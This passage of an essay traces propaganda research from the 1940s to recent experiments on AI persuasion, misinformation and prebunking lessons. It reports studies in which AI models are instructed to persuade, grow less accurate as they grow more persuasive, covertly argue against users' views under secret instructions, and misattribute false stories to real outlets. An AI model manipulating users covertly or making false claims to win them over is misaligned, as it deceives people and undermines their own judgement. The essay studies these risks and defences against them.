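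Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this explanation at Yale in 1951. Students read short articles on subjects such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. The copies were identical except that some named a source most students trusted, like the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others named one they distrusted, like the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students learned as many facts from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones, but immediately afterwards the trusted sources had a net effect of 23 points on their opinions and the distrusted ones only 7. Four weeks later, the effect of the trusted sources had fallen to 12 points and that of the distrusted ones had risen to 14.

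If this is right, it weakens the case for the oldest advice about propaganda, which was to find out where it comes from. Knowing the source protected the students on the day but hardly at all a month later. However, only 61 students completed all three questionnaires, and more than half of them could still name the source of an article after four weeks, so forgetting it cannot be the whole explanation. Other psychologists later tried seven times to show that a distrusted message actually becomes more persuasive over time, and failed each time. There is better evidence that a trusted source loses its advantage over time than that propaganda becomes more persuasive.

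### From protecting listeners to finding customers

The wartime experiments were not published until 1949, although the Army could presumably use the findings at once. By then researchers had many other clients. *Radio Research 1942-1943*, a collection that Lazarsfeld edited with Stanton, noted that his office had developed the panel to test radio propaganda and that it was "now widely used for commercial purposes". Two commercial agencies were also using the office's Program Analyzer, which recorded what listeners liked in a broadcast as they pressed buttons. Marshall had set out in 1937 to study listeners in terms other than what they bought, but about seven years later the methods had reached businesses that wanted to sell to them.

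The government was the other large customer for this research. Pooley (2023) dates communication research as a self-conscious field to the war, when first the Rockefeller Foundation and then the federal government brought researchers together to work on morale and propaganda. The Cold War kept them working on these subjects. Simpson reports that for years after the war, government money made up more than three-quarters of the budgets of Lazarsfeld's and Cantril's institutes and was often not publicly acknowledged. Schramm's reader, which became a standard textbook, began as training material for the United States Information Agency, the government's propaganda service abroad.

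The funding had more influence on which questions people asked than on whether their findings were true. Hovland reported failures as readily as successes, and the army had good reason to find out when its films didn't work. But while many sponsors would pay to learn how to make a message more persuasive, hardly anyone offered comparable sums to learn how listeners might resist one. Research on resistance made little progress between Osborn's experiment and the first work on inoculation in the 1950s.

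### Limited effects and Gitlin's objection

The Erie County and army studies supplied most of the evidence for what scholars later called limited effects, the view that mass media mostly reinforce existing opinions and seldom convert people. Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's who worked for CBS, wrote its best-known statement, *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He argued that people choose what to listen to, interpret it to suit themselves and talk it over with others who think as they do, so the media alone rarely change their opinions.

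Textbooks often presented this as a victory over the "magic bullet" theory, which held that propaganda affected every listener directly and in the same way. Schramm (1960), in *Mass Communications*, wrote that the picture of isolated individuals facing the media alone "was never accurate". Few serious writers had held quite such a simple theory. It could not account for Lippmann's stereotypes or for the responses of Cantril's listeners, who had reacted in at least four different ways.

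In 1978 the sociologist Todd Gitlin attacked the whole approach in *Media Sociology: The Dominant Paradigm*. He argued that Lazarsfeld and his followers had looked only for short-term changes in individual opinions, found few, and written as if the media had little power. They had left out the media's ability to decide which issues people argue about, which opinions seem respectable and which groups look dangerous. Keeping people's views as they are may be a form of power too, especially if those views suit whoever owns the stations. Gitlin thought the narrow measure came from the sponsors, because a company choosing where to advertise needs to know who will switch brands soon.

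Gitlin's main target was *Personal Influence* (1955), in which Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld studied how women in Decatur, Illinois, made up their minds about fashion, films, groceries and public affairs. A magazine publisher helped pay for the study. Gitlin pointed out that in 58 per cent of the changes of opinion on public affairs, the women could remember no conversation that had influenced them, and that the media had often played a part. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the media influence people mainly through opinion leaders.

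Katz replied in 1987 that he and his colleagues had studied short campaigns on purpose and had never said that only campaigns mattered. The record partly supports him. In 1948 Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton had written that propaganda works best when nobody can answer it, as in Nazi Germany, and that American media helped keep people content with the existing order. This is close to Gitlin's own view. But others who summarised the research tended to leave out such qualifications, and the finding that campaigns convert few voters became a claim that the media have little effect.

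Defenders of the older research could also say that short-term changes can at least be measured. If the media's deepest influence is on what everyone takes for granted, it is hard to find a comparison group free of that influence. Researchers have still managed to study some of what Gitlin wanted studied. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw showed that the issues undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important closely matched those that got the most news coverage, although the journalists may partly have been following the public. Wang's work on Coughlin shows that researchers can detect long-term influence even in votes.

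Gitlin was right that the 1940s studies could not justify general reassurance about the media. Even if their findings are correct, a medium that mainly strengthens what people already believe can still do great harm, as Nazi radio did in towns with a history of antisemitism.

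## What experiments show about persuasion by AI

Gitlin complained that media researchers measured only short-term changes in individual opinions. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure the same thing, with a design much like the one Hovland used on soldiers in 1945. Participants, usually members of a paid survey panel, rate how far they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly choose some of them to have a text conversation with an AI system that has instructions to change their minds. The others chat about something harmless or do not chat at all. Everyone rates the policy again and, after adjusting for where people started, the researchers calculate:

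*effect = average final rating after the persuasive conversation − average final rating without it*

An effect of 12 points may mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. Some researchers instead report how many more people in a hundred ended up in favour. The same change of opinion can look much larger on that measure, because a small shift can turn a neutral person into a supporter.

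### More facts and more mistakes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes one AI system more persuasive than another. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points in conversation, compared with about 7 when people read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, roughly two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained.

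Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared, had little effect. Giving the models information such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for an opinion added 0.4 points. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. The later training that developers use to shape how a model behaves made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

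Instructions mattered too. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the participant's own moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds. They had a chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

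The AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. An automated check, which the researchers validated using professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. The average combination made about six, and 16 per cent were inaccurate.

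The false claims were probably a by-product, since a model pushed to produce more facts may simply make more mistakes. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. As with card stacking, people cannot tell from the wording which claims are false.

### Champion debaters and canvassers

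In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament to find the best of 1,154 amateurs, and hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They did not tell the people on the receiving end whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

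| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

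The AI systems seem to have won largely by writing more. They sent 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

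The contest favoured fast typists, because nobody could paste in prepared text and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready answers might do better, and so might a canvasser at someone's door.

In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, most of the change had gone. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of 1.9 points is still notable after one short conversation.

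### From opinions to signatures

People give up nothing when they change a rating on a survey, so researchers have also tested whether AI can get them to act. In the experiment with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than people who had not heard an appeal.

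*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

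The conversations that changed the most opinions did not lead to the most petition signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and there was almost no correlation (0.05) between their effects on support for a petition and their effects on signing it. In the second, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the strategies.

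With so few combinations to compare, a moderate correlation of about 0.5 would also fit these results. The figures also don't show whether the people who signed were the ones who had changed their minds. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among people who did, which is a plausible explanation for the gap. A campaign that needs its sympathisers to vote or donate could therefore benefit from AI without converting anyone, and a survey of opinions would miss most of the effect.

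### A conversation against an advertisement

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared conversations with AI to video, which campaigns already use. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

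They also tested arguments against a higher minimum wage. The AI models moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used a result from an earlier experiment. That result was 9.7 points before they adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which is still less than the AI models' effect.

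In two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Telling a model to use facts did not always make it more persuasive. In the first experiment, it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. The number of claims a model makes may therefore matter less than the 2025 experiments suggested, at least for some models.

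The chatbots also had much more of people's time than advertisements do. A typical conversation in the August experiment contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than fit into a one-minute advertisement. But campaigns can show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, while they have to get voters to start a conversation and stay in it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that includes the cost of reaching people. By that estimate, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter and traditional methods cost $100, a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

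### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Paid participants have agreed to read what the chatbot writes, usually hear no reply from the other side, and answer the final questions within minutes. Outside an experiment, a voter can close the window and may hear the opposing argument from someone else. In Erie County in 1940, the people who might still have changed their minds followed the campaign least. Paying everyone on a survey panel to take part removes this obstacle to persuasion.

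For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had registered voters in three states use it for a month. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

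The hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive scale based on three questions showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. It moved people by about 12 per cent of the scale's range, close to the effects in the British experiments.

The chatbot had few chances to make its case. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Low exposure only partly explains why the hidden argument had less effect than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the argument was twice the overall effect, but still only about a fifth of the open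 conversation's. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income in each relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Some of the difference between 1 point and 21 probably reflects how quickly people forget. People answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, but they might have seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. The effect of hidden arguments was about three times as large among people who had had an opening for the subject in the previous day, although the researchers had not chosen this group at random.

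Users of the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to influence its customers would risk losing more of them.

### Alarm and scepticism

Based on their comparison with advertisements, Chen and colleagues fear that someone who gained control of the chatbots people rely on for political information could run a rapid campaign of mass persuasion. The British researchers who tested the debaters and canvassers worry that even if every campaign could use the same AI, the companies that build it could decide which positions it will argue for.

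Simon thinks these dangers are easy to exaggerate. In his view, "persuasiveness is actually the 'easy' part", while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an existing view is harder still. Velez and colleagues came close to testing the scenario that worries Chen and colleagues, and their result supports Simon's view. They also cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on how to vote. The people who do bring up politics are probably those most interested in it, whose opinions are hardest to change.

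The sceptics have the better evidence about present use, but it comes mostly from one experiment on one policy. The researchers had told their chatbot to be restrained and had not trained it to persuade. A company could instead slant its chatbot's answers to political questions that users raised themselves, without needing an artificial opening. Half a per cent of conversations is a lot when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. A hidden effect of 1 point, if it is real, could decide a close election.

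### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns began using AI on a large scale in the American midterm elections of November 2026, though mostly to make advertisements. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That multiple is less informative than it sounds, because it implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. For comparison, the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) counted $463 million of spending on advertisements for Senate candidates in two weeks that autumn.

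To find advertisements made with AI, the Wesleyan Media Project's researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for fabricated images. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports 164 such advertisements by early September, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 by mid-October. These are minimum figures, since federal law does not require campaigns to label AI and the less obvious uses are easy to miss. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

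PolitiFact found that one advertisement used a fabricated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his real social media posts. Talarico won the election. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90 per cent of the AI advertisements, and their party did badly in the election. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Republican strategists who think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

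The result is weak evidence that the advertisements failed to persuade, since the Republicans might have done worse without them. For the same reason, Roosevelt's landslide is weak evidence that Coughlin failed to persuade. A fabricated video also differs from what the experiments tested, because it sends everyone the same message. Some campaigns now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer.

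### A chatbot and a broadcaster

Coughlin could speak to millions of people in an hour, while an AI persuader has to draw each person into a conversation. The AI's speed gave it an advantage over the debaters in their contest, but it would not have the same advantage over a radio speaker, who could read aloud the roughly 1,900 words it wrote in a typical conversation in about thirteen minutes. Coughlin's listeners also came back every Sunday. Wang found lasting effects in the places with the best reception, but they followed years of broadcasts, a newspaper and a political movement, so they are a poor guide to what one conversation can do. It is still largely unknown whether repeated conversations with an AI would add up in a similar way.

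A chatbot can answer objections, unlike a scripted radio broadcast. The army's two-sided talk of 1945 left out the Soviet Union, which a chatbot could have addressed as soon as a soldier mentioned it. Lazarsfeld's team thought that friends and neighbours had this advantage over radio. It is hard to say how much answering objections contributes to AI's success, because the conversations in the 2025 experiments also contained far more text than the 200-word messages they beat. The debaters also lost to AI, even though they could answer objections.

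Radio stations needed a licence, but nobody needs one to run a persuasive model, and the small model that matched GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments is free to download. Most people, though, use chatbots from a handful of companies, whose position is more like that of NBC and CBS. An obscure group can build a persuasive model cheaply, but it still has to find the kind of audience the large companies already have.

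The most troubling difference may be that the conversations are private. Everyone could hear what Coughlin said, so WMCA's announcer could correct him, the Lees could mark up his speeches, and Wang could study the transcripts eighty years later. Normally only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot, so a rival candidate may never learn what the chatbot told a voter. Even the researchers who tested the debaters have released only 24 example conversations, partly because others could use the rest to train more persuasive models.

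Outsiders can still check a public chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and looking for changes in its answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. Clumsy interference is easy to spot. When Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball in May 2025, people noticed at once. An audit would be much harder if a campaign used its own system to send private messages to selected voters.

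### Checking a claim with a chatbot

In 1938, a listener who wanted to check Coughlin's figure for Jews on the Soviet Central Committee needed a list of its members. A listener today could ask a chatbot, and there is fairly good evidence that this would help. *Just the Facts* (2026) analyses three experiments in which an AI system tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, and reports that belief fell by between 13 and 17 points on a 100-point scale. Thomas Costello, who led two of those experiments, later led a study in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on the system's instructions.

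Ordinary chatbots also handle foreign propaganda reasonably well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to test six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

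The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though the test was lenient towards search engines. A search counted as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that people don't normally ask questions like those in the test.

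In an earlier NewsGuard test, in August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year before, according to The Decoder. Over that year the chatbots had gained web search and stopped refusing to answer. The 2026 test used different questions and fewer chatbots, so its better result does not prove that the chatbots improved.

Propagandists have also begun to write for chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, hoping AI systems would absorb them. A writer for Lawfare considers this a greater threat than the false material AI produces. NPR's results, which cover only English, suggest that the effort has had limited success in that language. NPR also cites a study in which models gave more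 favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese, probably because the state has so much control over what people publish in Chinese.

Some of the failed answers included a correction that few people would have found. When the journalists asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only the sixth paragraph of the answer mentioned that the chatbot could find no official confirmation.

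## Lessons against manipulation and what current trials find

A chatbot can help people check a claim after they hear it. Clyde Miller had wanted to make people harder to persuade beforehand, and in the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire took up the same aim. He compared persuasion to an infection, an analogy that *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) dates to 1961. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight off the real one. McGuire thought that people would resist a strong argument if they had first met a weak version of it along with a refutation, and he called this inoculation.

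He worked with beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. When students later met a strong attack on a belief, those who had read weak objections and replies to them kept more of that belief than those who had read only arguments in its favour. This properly tested resistance, which most school experiments of the 1930s and 1940s had not done. But the students had never needed to defend these beliefs, so a little practice could help a lot. Voters have usually heard plenty of arguments about taxes or immigration already, so practice may help them less.

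McGuire also protected only one belief at a time. Newer versions of his method, which their designers often call prebunking, teach people to spot techniques, much as the Institute for Propaganda Analysis did with its seven devices. In *Bad News*, a browser game, players produce their own misinformation using six common techniques. Short videos cover emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks, which are close to the Institute's name-calling. Google's prebunking campaign in Germany reached 21 million people, far more than the Institute ever did.

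### Spotting a technique and acting on it

The videos do seem to teach people to recognise manipulation techniques. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video about fearmongering to young British Instagram users. One to ten days later, they asked some of these users to identify the technique in an invented headline. About 60 per cent of those who had watched the video got it right, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points.

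Those numbers need care. The question had only two possible answers, so the control group scored below chance and the viewers only ten points above it. Only about 1 per cent of users answered, Instagram did not allow full randomisation, and the study counted only viewers who watched at least half the video. It also tested just one headline, which was manipulative, so a viewer who had learned to call everything manipulative would have answered correctly.

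Sze Yuh Nina Wang (not the Wang who studied Coughlin), Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people use what they learn. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through an imitation social media feed, and some of them watched a video about emotional manipulation partway through. When the posts were real tweets, the video did not change how often people liked or shared emotional ones. That result alone is not much of a failure, because emotional tweets can be honest. But the video also failed to reduce sharing when the researchers filled the feed with invented posts that used several kinds of manipulation. It worked only when every manipulative post used the one technique the video had just explained, and even then the effect was small.

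How long the lessons last depends partly on what they teach. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, a misleading petition lowered readers' estimates of how far scientists agree about global warming by about 5 points out of 100. Among people who had first read a text warning about such claims, the estimate rose by 7 points, so the text had evidently persuaded them as well as protected them. The protection shrank by almost half within eight days, but some remained after 29. The game *Bad News* had a large effect on how reliable people found misleading posts, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days.

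The video's effect lasted longer. In the largest experiment, 78 per cent of it remained after 29 days, and all of it remained if people had seen a short reminder. However, according to the article's discussion section, the effect of videos faded within two weeks. The experiment tested whether people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, which is closer to recognition. Maertens and colleagues found that memory of the lesson mattered more than motivation to resist. A pupil who learned the seven devices once in 1938 had probably forgotten most of them by the next election.

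### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who calls every story false will never fall for a false one. To separate skill from suspicion, researchers use two measures from signal detection theory, which Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, set out as follows:

*d′ = z(share of true stories accepted) − z(share of false stories accepted)*

*c = −½ × [z(share of true stories accepted) + z(share of false stories accepted)]*

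The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling true from false, and a higher c means they are more inclined to call anything false.

Suppose that people accept 70 per cent of true stories and 30 per cent of false ones before a lesson, and 60 and 20 per cent afterwards. Belief in false stories has fallen by a third, but people are barely better at telling true stories from false ones, with d′ rising only from 1.05 to 1.09. The lesson has mostly made them more suspicious of all stories, as shown by the rise in c from 0 to 0.29. That would be a poor result, because Pfänder and Altay found in 67 papers from 40 countries that people already make slightly more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

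Reviews that use these measures disagree. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training generally left discrimination unchanged and made people more likely to call things false. Only paying people for correct answers clearly helped.

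The two reviews covered different sets of experiments, which may explain some of the conflict. Simchon's co-authors also include van der Linden, who helped develop several of the lessons. His involvement doesn't make their result wrong, but independent tests of *Bad News* have been less favorable. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested the game with Indian headlines and found that players became no better at telling true from false and, overall, no more suspicious. An earlier reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had found that players became more suspicious.

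Longer media literacy courses may do more. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pools 49 experiments involving 81,155 people and reports a fairly large average improvement of 0.76 standard deviations in telling true from false, with bigger effects from several sessions than from one. It also reports an effect of 1.04 on sharing, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.16 that Wang and colleagues found in the most favourable of their feeds. I expect ordinary classroom results to be nearer the smaller figure.

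Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a newer lesson, designed with AI in mind, in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. The lesson taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, let them practise on three claims, and reminded them that a claim can use a persuasive technique and still be true. The 749 participants, some of whom had other briefings or none, then rated true claims and false ones written by AI. The full lesson did not significantly improve judgement on average. It helped with subjects people found unfamiliar, where the gap between their ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, although the true effect could have been close to zero.

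Belief in true claims stayed the same, which is encouraging. But participants had to explain every rating, and those who had taken the lesson minutes earlier named one of its strategies in only 4.1 per cent of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3 per cent for those who had no lesson. Guo and colleagues did not test how long the benefit lasted.

### Warning people about the chatbot

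Trials of warnings about AI measure resistance directly, because participants then talk to an AI that tries to change their minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The researchers told some participants beforehand that developers can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. This warning reduced opinion change by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect.

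Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero. This is limited reassurance, because people can keep their general trust in AI while ignoring sound arguments in a particular conversation. Orchinik and Rand call for tests on helpful persuasion. They also questioned people only immediately after the conversation.

The wording of a warning matters a great deal. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a prominent label of this kind on 1,500 British adults the week before the requirement took effect. Some participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

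| What participants saw | Change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label gave people little new information. Even without it, at least 98 per cent knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30 per cent falsely remembered seeing a label. Learning the chatbot's aim made people argue back more and judge the campaign behind it more harshly. Again, the researchers measured opinions immediately and did not test whether people became worse at accepting true claims.

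Disclosure may work less well in shops. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which telling shoppers about the promotion did not protect them from an AI pushing particular products. Perhaps shoppers already expect a seller to sell, so they learn little from the notice, just as people in Britain learned little from the plain label. A longer lesson is another option. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a tutorial in which people played a language model going through the stages of its training also reduced the effect of persuasive AI.

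### Seven techniques on true and false claims

All lessons in spotting persuasion techniques assume that the techniques are a useful sign of something wrong. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen tested how these techniques affect readers who have had no such lesson in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, published in *PLOS ONE* in November 2026. They recruited 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland in the spring of 2024. Each person read eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false. Five contained a persuasion technique and three were plain. Readers then rated their agreement with each underlying claim from 1 to 6.

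The table gives the change in agreement compared with a plain statement. The figures for false claims come from adding two of the coefficients that Bruns and colleagues report.

| Technique | An example of the wording | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "Renowned climate scientists are confident" | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | "There is no middle ground" | −0.11 | +0.09 |
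| Bandwagon | "99% of the population already knows" | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Casting doubt | Opponents lack "elementary knowledge" | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Loaded language | "It is foolish to" | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Name-calling | "paid lobbyists" | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | "It's that simple" | −0.25 | −0.19 |

Overall, the techniques lowered agreement with true claims by 0.15 points. They lowered agreement with false claims by 0.04 points, which was too little to rule out chance. All these effects are small compared with the gap in agreement between true and false claims, which the techniques narrowed from 1.26 points to 1.15.

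This may be partly because Europeans already tend to accept the true claims, which leaves more room for agreement to fall. The statements with techniques were also longer and harder to understand, and some used clumsy terms, such as "wannabe-experts", that a gifted propagandist would avoid. The effect remained after accounting for how easily people understood the statements, but the experiment covers only one subject, in writing, with no speaker. Coughlin's listeners heard name-calling week after week from a voice they liked, and may have reacted quite differently.

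### What a checklist would catch

Teaching pupils to trust a statement less when it contains one of these techniques helps only if false statements contain more of them than true ones do. Bruns and colleagues found all seven in both mainstream and misleading media. Guo and colleagues counted appeals to authority in about 65 per cent of 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, most of which were false or misleading. Without a matching count for ordinary true statements, pupils cannot tell from that figure how suspicious an appeal to authority should make them.

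Readers in the European experiment already rated true claims lower because of their style. A lesson that strengthened this habit would probably make them reject more true claims without protecting them much from false ones, since name-calling and bandwagon, two of the Institute's seven devices, did not make the false claims more persuasive. This prediction is an inference, because the experiment did not include a lesson. A good teacher could prevent some of the harm by teaching students to judge a claim's technique separately from its truth, as the Lees advised in 1939.

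Appeals to authority are the best candidate for a lesson, since they gave false claims the largest boost. But agreement among climate scientists is also an excellent reason to believe true claims about the climate, so pupils who learned to distrust any mention of experts would be worse off. They would instead have to ask which scientists are meant and check outside the text whether those scientists said it.

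The checklist helps even less against a chatbot that calmly offers many factual claims, some of them wrong, as the most persuasive AI did in the British experiments. A pupil looking for insults and bandwagon appeals would find few and might take the polite tone as a sign of honesty. The European results suggest that a persuader does better without the cruder techniques. Of the seven devices, only card stacking fits this chatbot well, and a list of devices never helped people much against card stacking.

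### Four things to teach

Suppose a campaign's chatbot politely tells a voter that a new housing law raised rents by 30 per cent in the next city. The figure is wrong, but several of the chatbot's other claims are right.

Naming techniques would probably not help this voter, because the sentence uses none. The skill is still worth teaching for cruder material, if the lesson includes true statements that use the same techniques. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, but made them better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

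The voter would catch the false figure by looking up the law. Some listeners to *The War of the Worlds* did something similar in 1938. Teachers now call one version of this lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others report about whoever made it. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) presents such skills as a complement to regulating platforms. Nobody has time to look up every claim during a conversation, so the voter has to pick the one or two that matter most.

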